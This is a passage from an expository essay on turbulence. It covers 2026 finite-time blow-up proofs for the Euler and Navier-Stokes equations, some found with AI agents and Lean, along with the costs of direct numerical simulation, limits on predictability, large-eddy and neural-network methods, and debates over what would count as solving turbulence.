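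Opinion about the Euler equations began to shift in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a frictionless fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. The simulation suggested that a singularity forms at the wall, and Jiajie Chen and Hou later proved this with computer assistance. Their approach became the usual one. *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026) describes it as computing an approximate solution that shrinks while keeping its shape, then proving that a true solution stays close to it until the singularity forms.

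A wall makes blow-up easier to find but less informative, because the singularity may exist only because of the wall. In September 2026 Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar reported a candidate singularity for the Euler equations without walls or a force. They found it by training a neural network to satisfy the equations. Tao (2026) called it promising and noted that nobody had yet proved its stability.

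Córdoba and his student Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different route that did not rely on computers. They build the solution in layers, each finer than the last. Write the equations as $N(\mathbf u)=\mathbf f$, where *N* stands for everything except the force. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, summarises the method as adding to a slowly varying flow $\mathbf u_{lo}$ a rapidly varying correction $\mathbf u_{hi}$ such that

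$$N(\mathbf u_{lo}+\mathbf u_{hi})-N(\mathbf u_{lo})\approx 0 .$$

The correction then needs very little extra force, and the fluid's own motion makes it grow. In these constructions it grows exponentially through the term $(\mathbf u_{hi}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf u_{lo}$, which also transfers energy from a laminar flow to a small disturbance. Tao (2026) stresses that there is "barely any feedback" from the fine layer to the coarse one. One reason is that incompressibility makes the fluid in a simple wave move at right angles to the direction in which the velocity varies, so to a first approximation the wave does not carry itself along.

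Once a layer has grown, its velocity gradients are steeper than those of the flow that produced it, so it can make the next layer grow faster. Suppose each layer must grow a millionfold, which takes about 14/*A* in a flow with velocity gradient *A*. If each layer ends up with a gradient ten times that of the previous one, each stage takes a tenth as long as the one before, and infinitely many stages together take only 11 per cent longer than the first alone.

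The hard part is keeping the force smooth. A small leftover force of size δ that varies with wavenumber *k* has an *m*-th derivative of about $\delta k^m$. For the total force to be smooth, the leftovers must shrink faster than $k^{-m}$ for every *m*. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that solutions of the Euler equations with a force can blow up, but their force had only a limited number of derivatives. With Fan Zheng they extended the method to a version of Navier-Stokes in which friction acts more weakly on small eddies than real viscosity does.

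Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Buckmaster, at New York University, removed this defect for the Euler equations. On 7 September 2026, they announced a blow-up with a smooth force. They relied heavily on language models and checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

### OpenAI's shrinking vortex

The next day, OpenAI published a proof for the Navier-Stokes equations themselves. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only within a bounded region and for a limited time, that sets a fluid at rest in motion and makes its greatest speed grow without bound as time approaches 1. The flow stays smooth until then, and its kinetic energy stays bounded. No smooth solution with bounded energy can continue past time 1 under the same force, which proves alternative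 C. Because the motion occupies a bounded region, it can also be placed in a periodic box, which proves alternative D.

A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched its first agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports on the dispute that followed. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had benefited from unpublished work done with its models, and the company replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen that work.

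Any incompressible flow satisfies the Navier-Stokes equations if one defines the force as the sum of the other terms. It is therefore easy to write down a flow that blows up, but hard to find one whose force stays smooth, because terms that each become infinite must cancel almost perfectly.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex that shrinks to a point. Fluid spirals in towards an axis and escapes along it in both directions, and it spins faster as it moves inwards, as a skater does with folded arms. Viscosity carries some of the rotation back out. Let τ be the time left before blow-up and *a* a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Apart from constant factors, the core obeys

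$$\text{radius}\sim\tau^{1/2},\qquad \text{height}\sim\tau^{1/2-a},\qquad \text{speed}\sim\tau^{-1/2-a},\qquad \text{energy}\sim\tau^{1/2-3a}.$$

This speed is that of motion around and along the axis. Inward motion is slower, of order $\tau^{-1/2}$ at most. With *a* = 0.005, when the remaining time falls by a factor of 10,000, the core becomes 100 times narrower and 95 times shorter, its speed grows by a factor of 105, and its energy falls by a factor of 87.

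If *a* were zero, these would be the shrinking copies described above. Earlier theorems had ruled out an unforced blow-up that shrinks continuously in exactly that way, at least for broad classes of flows. Because *a* is small but not zero, the Reynolds number of the rotation grows as $\tau^{-a}$, so the effect of viscosity on the rotation very slowly becomes relatively weaker. The Reynolds number of the inward motion stays bounded, so viscosity remains significant there until the blow-up.

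Far from the axis, the fluid circles and slows down through friction, which requires no external force. The core also satisfies the equations to a first approximation. But in the ring where these two regions join, the momentum does not balance. Supplying the missing momentum would take an external force that becomes infinite.

In the proof, the fluid supplies it instead. A tiny external force starts ripples in the ring, and the vortex amplifies them. A parcel of fluid that circles too fast for its position drifts outwards. If the rotation falls off steeply enough with distance, the parcel's speed then exceeds that of its new surroundings by even more, and it drifts faster. The differences in rotation also shorten the ripples' wavelength, until viscosity damps them. While the ripples last, the products of their velocities give a Reynolds stress, which carries momentum across the ring. This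 stress is unknown in ordinary turbulence, but here the ripples are chosen to give it the required value.

In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote the argument in two parts to make it readable, and they claim no original mathematical contribution. The first part builds the vortex and uses a simpler linear model to explain its core. The second deals with the ripples and explains why the two halves of the proof depend on each other. Reversing a ripple reverses both velocities in the product, so the direction of the momentum it carries stays the same. Two families of ripples can therefore produce only positive mixtures of two directions, so the vortex must be shaped so that the missing stress lies between them.

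The ripples leave smaller errors, which repeated rounds of ripples and adjustments reduce further. The resulting force fades to zero faster than any power of the distance to the singular point, so the fluid's own motion, rather than an infinite force, makes the speed infinite there.

Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, objects that the proof checked in Lean does not correspond to the written one. The theorem does not depend on that correspondence, because a formal proof of the right statement is enough. But the Lean code does little to explain why a fluid can blow up, and a careful human reading such as Lei and Ren's is more useful for that.

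### Blow-up without a force

In *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, OpenAI also proved blow-up with no force, starting from a velocity that is smooth and zero outside a bounded region. The proof uses layers again, but without a force to absorb the errors, the flow must satisfy the equations exactly at every stage.

*Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (Zheng, 2026) explains in detail a construction that proceeds in stages. Each stage starts with an exact smooth flow and adds a fine wave to its starting velocity. The waves are small enough that the starting velocity is still smooth after all of them are added. The existing flow later amplifies each wave. Over successive stages, the times of amplification approach a finite time *T* and the velocity gradients grow without limit. If the flow with all the waves stayed smooth through *T*, it would stay close to the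 flows of the later stages, so its gradients would be unbounded, which contradicts its smoothness.

This argument shows that the flow breaks down no later than *T*, but not exactly when or where. It also does not show whether a slightly different starting velocity would lead to blow-up. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) reports that Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu have since written a human-readable proof of unforced Euler blow-up, which has also been checked in Lean.

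On 20 November 2026 Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof for the Navier-Stokes equations without a force. A smooth unforced flow that blows up is a counterexample to A if it occupies infinite space and to B if it is periodic. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) therefore describes the result as stronger than OpenAI's.

The proof follows the older, computational route. Alpöge and Buckmaster first compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at regular intervals, each time smaller and faster, like the chain of shrinking copies. Its shape can change between repetitions, unlike flows that shrink continuously without changing shape. They then prove that an exact solution lies close to the computed one. The result is checked in Lean. In November, Tao thought that the general strategy was clear but that the paper still needed work to become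 a properly written proof.

### What blow-up means for turbulence

Blow-up and Kolmogorov's energy cascade both move energy to smaller scales. In the cascade, smaller eddies are slower, and viscosity eventually stops them. In a blow-up, speed must instead rise as size shrinks, roughly in inverse proportion or faster, to overcome viscosity. In the multifractal picture, this corresponds to an exponent *h* of about −1, compared with 1/3 in Kolmogorov's theory.

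If such events contributed noticeably to turbulence, the scaling exponents of the velocity differences should decline at high enough orders. The measured exponents level off instead. So blow-up either does not occur in the flows that experimenters study or is too rare to affect these averages. The 2026 proofs also do not give values for the von Kármán constant, the constant in the two-thirds law or any of the anomalous exponents.

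The singularity would also not occur in a real fluid, because the equations' assumptions would stop holding before it formed. In *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls*, Duraiswami (2026) computed an approximate core for OpenAI's vortex and examined which assumption would fail first. In a liquid, it is the assumption that the fluid stays liquid. The pressure on the axis drops by about 0.34 to 0.61 times the density times the square of the greatest rotation speed, so in water at atmospheric pressure, vapour bubbles would form once that speed reached roughly 13 to 17 m/s.

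In a gas, the assumption of constant density fails first. A vortex in air with a Reynolds number of 1,000, based on its radius, reaches the speed of sound at a radius of 0.044 mm, about 600 times the distance a molecule travels between collisions. Duraiswami found no sign that anyone could build or fully compute a flow with this mechanism. That study preceded the unforced proof, but an unforced vortex that kept speeding up would meet the same obstacles.

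OpenAI interprets the singularity as the point where a fluid can no longer be treated as continuous and one would have to follow its particles instead. This is only partly right for air and water, because compression or boiling would usually come first, and other continuum equations describe both. Still, the constant-density equations cannot be correct at all scales if they predict infinite speeds. Deng, Hani and Ma's derivation of these equations from colliding molecules holds only while the solution stays smooth, and we now know that for some starting velocities it stays smooth only for a finite time.

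Blow-up may still be common but hard to notice, and *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) offers some support for this. The proof starts with any smooth flow, brings the fluid to rest in a tiny region shortly before a chosen time, and inserts a shrunken copy of OpenAI's vortex there. Because the vortex sits in still fluid, it does not interact with the rest of the flow. Making the copy's lengths 100 times smaller makes the peak force a million times larger, but the force acts in such a small region and for such a short time that its total size, by one standard measure, is ten times smaller. Any smooth force can therefore be turned into one that makes the fluid blow up by a change that is as small as one likes in this measure.

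The conclusion depends on how one measures closeness. Cao and colleagues use a family of measures that also account for how steeply the force varies, where a number *s* sets how many derivatives count. The change in force needed to insert the vortex can be made arbitrarily small only if *s* is less than 1/2. When *s* is 1/2 or more, a sufficiently small force on a fluid at rest never causes blow-up. Even below 1/2, the theorem does not show that blow-up is likely. Similarly, every number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, but a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost certainly not a fraction. No one has shown that wind, pumps or stirring have an appreciable chance of producing the required force.

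The blow-up of unforced Euler flows bears more directly on turbulence, because without walls or a force the zeroth law could hold only if the frictionless flow broke down first. We now know for certain that some of these flows break down, but the proof covers them only up to the breakdown and doesn't establish what happens to their energy afterwards.

For these reasons, the flows do seem contrived as far as the statistics of turbulence are concerned. When the first of the September results appeared, Tao wrote that solving such mathematical problems is "only a proxy goal" for understanding, and that without that understanding even the Navier-Stokes problem matters much less than its fame suggests. The layered constructions do add some understanding, because they show in detail how a large, slow motion can create a smaller, faster one, which Kolmogorov's theory leaves out. But every wave in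 a layered flow has a chosen size, direction and starting time, whereas waves in a turbulent stream arise on their own and act back on the eddies that feed them.

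## If the equations are known, why not compute the flow?

A computer can solve the Navier-Stokes equations without any theory of turbulence. It stores the velocity at points on a grid, calculates the acceleration at each point from the equations, moves the flow forward by a short time step, and repeats. If the grid is fine enough to capture every eddy, the calculation needs no closure. Physicists call this direct numerical simulation, or DNS. It supplies much of the data that theories of turbulence have to fit, but it takes far too much computation for most flows in engineering and weather. Even when a computer can complete the simulation, it can't forecast individual eddies for long.

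### The cost of holding every eddy

The largest eddies are $\mathrm{Re}^{3/4}$ times the size of the smallest, whose size is the Kolmogorov length η. A cube as wide as the largest eddies, with grid points about η apart, therefore needs

$$N=\left(\frac L\eta\right)^3=\mathrm{Re}^{9/4}$$

points. The grid also limits the time step, because the calculation goes wrong if fluid crosses much more than one grid spacing per step. A step can last only about $\eta/U$, so following the flow for the time $L/U$ takes another $\mathrm{Re}^{3/4}$ steps. The total work is

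$$\mathrm{Re}^{9/4}\times\mathrm{Re}^{3/4}=\mathrm{Re}^3 .$$

For the air flowing at 10 m/s past a one-metre object, Re is 670,000. Simulating one cubic metre of this flow requires a grid with about 23,000 points along each side, or $1.3\times10^{13}$ in all. Computing a tenth of a second of flow takes at least $3\times10^{17}$ grid-point updates. Storing the velocity at every grid point for a single instant takes about 150 terabytes.

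The atmosphere is much harder to compute. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, put the Reynolds number of a 10 m/s wind at about $10^9$ for eddies a kilometre across, which requires roughly $2\times10^{20}$ grid points. Computing power has grown about a millionfold every 25 years. If that continued, computers would be able to handle the cubic kilometre about 40 years after they could first handle the cubic metre.

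Rouhi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Leveraging unstructured grids for direct numerical simulations of wall turbulence* that the number of points on a conventional grid for a channel grows as the cube of the friction Reynolds number. Matching the grid spacing to the local size of the smallest eddies lowered the exponent to 2.47 and changed the main statistics by less than 1 per cent. With that exponent, a tenfold rise in the friction Reynolds number needs about 300 times as many points instead of 1,000.

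Using too coarse a grid distorts the flow as well as blurring it. In *Let's Do Turbulence Right*, Plattner, Paischer and Brandstetter (2026) took a flow that needs 1,024 grid points per side and reran it on coarser grids with the same viscosity. Energy built up at the smallest sizes the grid could hold. Velocity gradients became stronger on average but lost some of the asymmetry and rare extremes of real turbulence. In a separate test of arithmetic precision, 16-bit numbers worked as well as 64-bit ones, but with 8-bit numbers the flow froze, probably because rounding erased the small change made in each step.

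### From 32 points to 32,768

Steven Orszag and G. S. Patterson ran the first direct simulation of three-dimensional turbulence in 1972, on a grid with 32 points along each side. They wrote the velocity as a sum of waves, which makes the computed derivatives very accurate and reduces solving for the pressure to division. The largest simulations in periodic boxes still work this way.

Specialists rate these runs by the Taylor Reynolds number $\mathrm{Re}_\lambda$, which was at most 64 in 1972. The ordinary Reynolds number, based on the typical velocity fluctuation and the size of the large eddies, is about $0.03\,\mathrm{Re}_\lambda^2$. By 2003 the grid had 4,096 points per side. *Generation of intense dissipation in high Reynolds number turbulence* (2021) uses grids of up to 12,288 points per side, at $\mathrm{Re}_\lambda$ of up to 1,300. *Scaling exponents saturate in three-dimensional isotropic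 turbulence* uses grids of up to 16,384 points per side, with computations run on the Blue Waters machine in Illinois and another supercomputer in Texas.

P. K. Yeung and colleagues at Georgia Tech doubled that on Frontier, a machine in Tennessee that can perform more than $10^{18}$ operations per second. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *the new frontier of fluid turbulence simulations 35 trillion grid points* (2026) describes the run as the largest of its kind. Its grid has 32,768 points along each edge, as many as Orszag and Patterson had in their entire grid. $\mathrm{Re}_\lambda$ was 2,500, so the ordinary Reynolds number was about 190,000.

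The $\mathrm{Re}^3$ rule predicts the amount of computation well in practice. Going from $\mathrm{Re}_\lambda=1{,}000$ to 2,500 raises Re by a factor of 6.25, so the rule predicts 244 times as much work. Yeung's team needed four times as many points in each direction and about 256 times as much work to simulate the same span of time.

Their grid has almost three times as many points as the cubic metre of air needs. But the simulated fluid fills a box without walls, whereas the one-metre object has a thin layer of slowed air on its surface and a wake several metres long. The run was also very short, because each step took about 13 seconds and the team estimated that simulating ten turnover times of the largest eddies would take two years or more of almost continuous computing. Instead, they ran long simulations on coarser grids, refined the grid for brief bursts, and averaged over the bursts.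 This works for the smallest eddies, which adjust quickly, but gives little information about slow changes in the large ones.

Channel simulations are still much smaller. *Full Turbulence Simulation of Channel Flow at $Re_{\tau} \approx 1000$* (2026) resolves the Kolmogorov length in every direction at a friction Reynolds number of only about 1,000. One purpose was to check whether grid spacings chosen for slower flows remain adequate for faster ones.

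### Why one computed flow is not a forecast

Suppose that a computer could follow all the air around the object. Its starting velocities would still contain some error. While the error δ is very small, it grows exponentially:

$$\delta(t)\approx\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

In 1979 David Ruelle argued that the fastest eddies, whose turnover time is $(\nu/\varepsilon)^{1/2}$, set the rate λ, called the Lyapunov exponent. This makes λ about $\mathrm{Re}^{1/2}\,U/L$, or 8,000 per second in the example, so an error grows tenfold in about 0.3 milliseconds. In simulations, λ rises somewhat more steeply with the Reynolds number, with powers between 0.53 and 0.66, according to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle, 2026).

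If errors grew no faster than exponentially, a small enough starting error would keep a forecast accurate for as long as one liked. In 1969 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, proposed that flows with eddies of many sizes have a limited range of prediction, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

His argument runs the energy cascade backwards. An error in the eddies of one size spoils those twice as large in about one turnover time, these spoil the next size up, and so on. The turnover times, which are proportional to $\ell^{2/3}$, add up to the same short total as for energy on its way down:

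$$T=\frac LU\left(1+2^{-2/3}+2^{-4/3}+\ldots\right)\approx2.7\,\frac LU ,$$

however many sizes there are. In the example this is 0.27 seconds. Suppose someone has measured every eddy down to 1 cm and now measures down to 1 mm, which takes a thousand times as many instruments. By this estimate, the forecast gets 6 milliseconds longer.

Because of friction, this argument holds only for errors larger than the velocity of the smallest eddies, 0.35 m/s here. Smaller errors grow exponentially, so reducing them further does extend the prediction in principle. According to a formula from Valadão and colleagues, extending it by a single *L/U*, or a tenth of a second, would require a starting error about $10^{355}$ times smaller than that velocity. The random motion of molecules rules this out. It makes the average velocity of a parcel of air the size of the smallest eddies fluctuate by about 0.2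 mm/s, and an error of that size grows to 0.35 m/s in about a millisecond.

Lorenz estimated a limit of slightly over two weeks for predicting the weather. His general argument is widely accepted, but his model is not. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that he combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with a $k^{-5/3}$ energy spectrum. The spectrum matters because if energy fell as $k^{-3}$, eddies of every size would have the same turnover time, and the sum above would grow without limit as smaller eddies were added.

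Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined sets of forecasts for two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. Forecasts of such storms may therefore often fail because meteorologists don't know enough about the large scales, rather than because errors spread up from the smallest scales.

### Spontaneous stochasticity

Lorenz's idea has a sharper mathematical form. In a flow with Kolmogorov's scaling, two particles a distance *r* apart separate at a speed proportional to $r^{1/3}$. In suitable units,

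$$\frac{dr}{dt}=r^{1/3},\qquad r(0)=0 .$$

One solution is *r* = 0 forever. Another is $r=(2t/3)^{3/2}$, in which two particles that start at the same point drift apart. The equation doesn't determine which happens. With some viscosity, the velocity is smooth at small distances, and only the first solution remains. But if there is also a little random noise, and the viscosity goes to zero before the noise does, the particles separate at random even in the limit of zero noise. Physicists call this spontaneous stochasticity. Theorists first found it in Kraichnan's model of a dye in a random flow.

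The same thing may happen to the whole velocity field. *The real butterfly effect* argues that Lorenz's famous phrase referred to this stronger limit, not to ordinary chaos. Eyink agrees that the limit is important but thinks the article misplaced its origin. He traces it to the frictionless Euler equations, whose weak solutions are not unique, rather than to the Navier-Stokes equations. His reading fits the arithmetic above better, because at any fixed viscosity a smooth flow does depend continuously on its starting state, though this continuity is of no practical use.

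Much of the numerical evidence comes from simplified systems such as shell models, which represent all the eddies of one size with a single variable and couple it to the variables for neighbouring sizes. Valadão and colleagues ran pairs of shell models with identical starting values and different thermal noise. Once the difference between the two runs exceeded the velocity of the smallest eddies, its square grew at a rate of about ε, whatever the viscosity. In the example, ε is 1,000 m²/s³, so the error would reach 10 m/s in about a tenth of a second. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) likewise concludes that molecular noise takes only a few turnover times to affect the largest scales. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) reports the same spread to the largest scales in a specially designed chain of elements, with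 noise of strength $10^{-13}$.

Valadão and colleagues also modeled a literal butterfly as a disturbance only at scales smaller than the smallest eddies. Friction first shrank the disturbance by several orders of magnitude. It later grew exponentially, but by then it could be weaker than the thermal noise, which would make its effects indistinguishable from those of the molecules.

As of mid-2025, no one had tested spontaneous stochasticity in the full three-dimensional equations, even numerically, according to *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025). That paper tests it on a reduced set of waves. *Beyond chaos* reports that simulations of unstable layers show spontaneous stochasticity, but calls the laboratory evidence on separating particles inconclusive.

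Granero Belinchon and colleagues used laboratory data to study how errors grow, without repeating an experiment from the same starting state. They searched a 1,000-second record from a French wind tunnel, with an $\mathrm{Re}_\lambda$ of about 2,500, for pairs of moments when the velocity had followed nearly the same course, and then measured how each pair diverged. The error grew exponentially at first, then as a power of time, and finally levelled off. After about a third of a second, or 3.5 turnover times, it no longer depended on how similar the two moments had been. This agrees with Lorenz, but the probe measured only one velocity component at one point. Two moments that match in three successive readings can differ everywhere else in the tunnel, so part of the divergence probably comes from differences that were already there.

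### What remains predictable

None of this changes the statistics. In the shell models, thermal noise changed individual runs but not the scaling exponents in the inertial range. Yeung compares working with statistics to giving the probability of rain next week instead of calculating how much will fall. A run is still useful for statistics after it no longer resembles any particular flow.

### Fluids that can simulate a computer

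Some questions about a fluid have no general method of solution, even if we know its velocity exactly. Cristopher Moore raised this possibility in the early 1990s. He started from a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time.

The position of a point (*x*, *y*) can store the whole tape. Let the symbols to the right of the machine's head be the decimal digits of *x*, and those to the left the digits of *y*. Moving the head one cell to the right multiplies *x* by ten, drops the digit before the decimal point, and puts that digit at the front of *y*. Geometrically, this stretches a square in one direction, squeezes it in the other, and rearranges the pieces. Each step of the machine thus moves the point.

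Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas built a flow that carries out such a map. A fluid particle leaves a small disc and returns to it at the point that represents the next state of the tape. *Universality in computable dynamical systems* (2025) explains that a link with contact geometry turns this motion into a steady solution of the Euler equations in a curved three-dimensional space. Later constructions work in ordinary flat space, and *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) extends the idea to viscous fluids.

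*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) quotes the definition that such flows satisfy. For every input to a universal Turing machine, one can compute a starting point and a region such that the particle enters the region if and only if the machine halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether such a machine will halt. So no algorithm can decide, for every starting point and region, whether the particle will ever enter the region.

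This has little bearing on typical turbulence. The velocity at each point in these flows never changes, so they are not turbulent, and the undecidable question is about the path of one particle. The computation also requires the particle's starting position to be exact to infinitely many digits. If the thirteenth decimal place is wrong, the error reaches the machine's head after about 13 moves in one direction. Thermal noise would erase the tape almost at once. Even when no algorithm can answer a question for every starting point, the answer may be easy to find for nearly all of them, or for the average. Tao had hoped to use a fluid computer to make a solution of the Navier-Stokes equations blow up, but OpenAI's proof used a shrinking vortex instead.

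### Computing only the large eddies

When simulating every eddy would take too much computing power, engineers often compute only the large ones, in a method called large-eddy simulation. They blur the velocity over a distance Δ, about one grid spacing. As in Onsager's argument, the blurred velocity obeys the Navier-Stokes equations with an extra stress, which represents the eddies too small for the grid, so the closure problem remains only for those eddies.

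In 1963 Joseph Smagorinsky gave the small eddies a viscosity of their own,

$$\nu_t=(C_s\Delta)^2\,|\bar S| ,$$

where $|\bar S|$ is the rate at which the blurred flow deforms and $C_s$ is a constant of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. This is Prandtl's mixing length with the grid spacing in place of the distance from a wall.

With Δ = 1 cm, the cubic metre of air needs a million points instead of $1.3\times10^{13}$, and the time steps can be more than 200 times longer. This reduces the amount of computation by a factor of about three billion. If Kolmogorov's spectrum holds, the unresolved eddies contain only about 5 per cent of the kinetic energy. According to K41, they should also be alike in every flow, so a single rule for them is easier to justify than the closure in a Reynolds-averaged model, which has to represent the large eddies too.

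Large-eddy simulation loses its computational advantage near a surface. On a flat plate, the layer of slowed air is at most 25 mm thick and the important eddies within it are much smaller, so a 1 cm grid misses most of what causes the friction. Engineers must then either refine the grid almost to DNS resolution or add a model of the wall, usually one that relies on the logarithmic law. Large-eddy simulation also does not directly show bursts smaller than the grid.

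### Networks trained on simulated turbulence

Neural networks can do part of this work. Some supply the missing stress in a coarse simulation. Others, called emulators, learn from DNS how a flow changes over a short time, then predict the later flow using much less computation than DNS.

An early test by King, Hennigh and colleagues, *From Deep to Physics-Informed Learning of Turbulence* (2018), shows why realistic pictures are not enough. They trained one network on separate snapshots from DNS. Its output had nearly the right energy spectrum but too few extreme velocity gradients. Two networks trained on sequences of snapshots reproduced these extremes better but did worse on the scaling exponents. King and colleagues attributed the worse exponents to insufficient spatial resolution.

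More recent work uses far more data. *Pixel-Resolved Long-Context Learning for Turbulence at Exascale* (2025) brings such training to Frontier-class computers. Plattner and colleagues used a 28.9-terabyte simulation to test whether a network can store a flow it has already seen, which is easier than predicting one. The networks kept the large eddies but weakened the small ones. Some matched individual snapshots equally well but differed in how accurately they reproduced the changes between them. The usual training target, the average squared error in velocity, explains much of this, because the smallest eddies contribute very little to it even though they have the steepest gradients.

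Plattner and colleagues note that much of the field has studied closures, two-dimensional flows or single snapshots, so these results don't yet show how well networks handle three-dimensional turbulence as it evolves. There is even less evidence here about flows unlike the training data, which King and colleagues left for later work. Whittaker, Janik and Oz (2023) warn in *Neural Network Complexity of Chaos and Turbulence* that a network can perform well on familiar data and badly on other data.

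Their own network suggests how this happens. It learned to distinguish images of turbulent two-dimensional flow from merely chaotic flow with at least 99 per cent accuracy. They altered images until its classification changed, and found that it was relying on the spectrum. A pattern with the right spectrum but the wrong dynamics might therefore pass as turbulence. An emulator trained at one Reynolds number faces a similar problem at a higher one, where there are smaller eddies and more violent bursts than any in its training data. It will still produce a flow, but as with the k-epsilon model, there won't necessarily be any sign that something is wrong.

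### What direct simulation has settled

DNS has shown that the Navier-Stokes equations are enough to produce the main features of turbulence. A simulation contains only these equations, a stirring force and boundaries, yet it develops a spectrum close to $k^{-5/3}$, thin tubes of fast rotation, and scaling exponents that depart from K41. Because the departures also appear in simulations, they can't be explained by faulty probes or by the conversion of times into distances.

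The Frontier runs also show that very fast rotation is more common than equally extreme dissipation, but that the two grow more extreme with the Reynolds number at nearly the same rate. The spectrum is slightly steeper than $k^{-5/3}$, as intermittency would suggest, with a bump just before the scales where friction dominates. The dimensionless dissipation rate falls slightly until $\mathrm{Re}_\lambda$ reaches about 1,500 and then stays just above 0.4. This favours the zeroth law over the slow decline that Iyer and colleagues extrapolated. But the evidence that the rate levels off comes from the two highest Reynolds numbers, and the bursts were too short for the large eddies to change much.

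Whether such a computation counts as a solution depends partly on the definition, but reproducing a phenomenon is different from explaining it. A simulation includes every cause at once, so its agreement with experiment doesn't show which causes matter. One snapshot from Frontier takes up half a petabyte. Researchers can measure the sixth-order exponent from such data, but the measurement doesn't explain why the exponent is near 1.8 instead of 2, or show whether it would be the same at ten times the Reynolds number.

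Simulations are most useful for explaining turbulence when researchers use them to test a simpler idea. Researchers used the 14,000 simulations of pipe flow this way, to test an idea about how turbulent puffs decay. A single run would only have shown one puff decaying.

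## In what sense is turbulence still unexplained?

Whether turbulence is still unsolved, now that computers can simulate it, depends on what a solution should provide, and specialists don't agree on this. According to McComb, Katepalli Sreenivasan ended a review in 1999 by asking, in effect, how anyone would recognise that the problem had been solved. In 2025 Sreenivasan and Jörg Schumacher published another review under the title *What Is the Turbulence Problem, and When May We Regard It as Solved?*

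Physicists and engineers have used at least four standards for what counts as explaining turbulence: predictions accurate enough to be useful, the ability to compute any flow, a derivation from the Navier-Stokes equations, and a physical picture of why the measured quantities have the values they do.

### What Feynman said

Talks and articles on turbulence often quote Richard Feynman as calling it the most important unsolved problem of classical physics. The quotation site Today in Science History gives *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* as the source, but the closest passage, in the third chapter of the first volume, is worded differently. It opens by describing the analysis of circulating or turbulent fluids as a problem "common to many fields, that is very old, and that has not been solved" (quoted in Johnson, 2021, *The squeezes, stretches, and whirls of turbulence*). Feynman doesn't rank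 the problem there or mention classical physics, so the famous sentence is probably a paraphrase.

Horace Lamb, whose textbook generations of students had used to learn hydrodynamics, made a similar remark in 1932, long before Feynman. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), Lamb, then 82, said that he hoped to be enlightened in heaven about quantum electrodynamics and turbulence, and that he was optimistic about the former.

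Feynman's passage continues with an example that is more useful than the slogan. He said that nobody could work out, from first principles and the properties of water, how much pressure is needed to push a given flow of water at high speed through a very long pipe. In conference remarks published in 2018, Sreenivasan listed the same question among those that outsiders still ask turbulence researchers. The answer to Feynman's question differs under each of the four standards.

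### Accurate enough to use

By the 1930s, engineers could predict the pressure using either the logarithmic law of the wall, with two measured constants, or Johann Nikuradse's friction measurements. If such predictions count as a solution, the problem was solved about thirty years before Feynman posed it.

Many people who work with fluids are content with this. In an online discussion of the 2025 review, an industrial fluid dynamicist considered turbulence solved for most useful applications, because existing models are good enough at the scales engineers usually deal with. In *What is the turbulence problem, and when can we say it's solved?*, jadelord replied that each simulation of a city or a car still needs its own specialised models and considerable expertise. Sreenivasan similarly observes that atmospheric scientists and astrophysicists get working answers from approximations that turbulence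 specialists find illogical.

Models that are good enough for a pipe may not be good enough for an aircraft. In *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company that specialises in turbulence, says that developing a new airplane can take ten years and cost $30 billion. He attributes roughly half of the time and money to physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests, which companies need because the software is poor. Some researchers want to control flows as well as predict them. *One important step to solve turbulence* describes control as the ultimate goal, for instance to reduce the drag on vehicles.

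### Computing it on demand

In *Resource Letter TF-1* (1999), the New York University physicist Mark Nelkin compared turbulence with two older problems, the theory of liquids and the theory of the critical point, where a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable. He recalls that physicists once regarded both as unsolved. A theoretical breakthrough then came for the critical point, a method called the renormalization group. The theory of liquids had no such breakthrough, but physicists came to regard it as solved as computer simulations of the molecules gradually became able to reproduce the most important measurements.

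Nelkin thought physicists might settle for the same kind of answer for turbulence as they had for liquids, even though turbulence's power laws look more like those of the critical point. He didn't consider simulation a substitute for understanding, and he ruled it out as a way to compute flows at high Reynolds numbers. Typical laboratory flows had Reynolds numbers of 10,000 to 100,000, which simulations at the time couldn't reach. The largest simulation on the Frontier supercomputer has since reached about 190,000.

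Simulation can now also answer Feynman's question, at least in the literal form that he said nobody could answer. The garden pipe, 2.5 cm wide and fed at two atmospheres, has a friction Reynolds number of about 8,000, and simulations of smooth, straight pipes have reached 12,000. A computer can therefore find the pressure from the equations and the density and viscosity of water, with no fitted constant.

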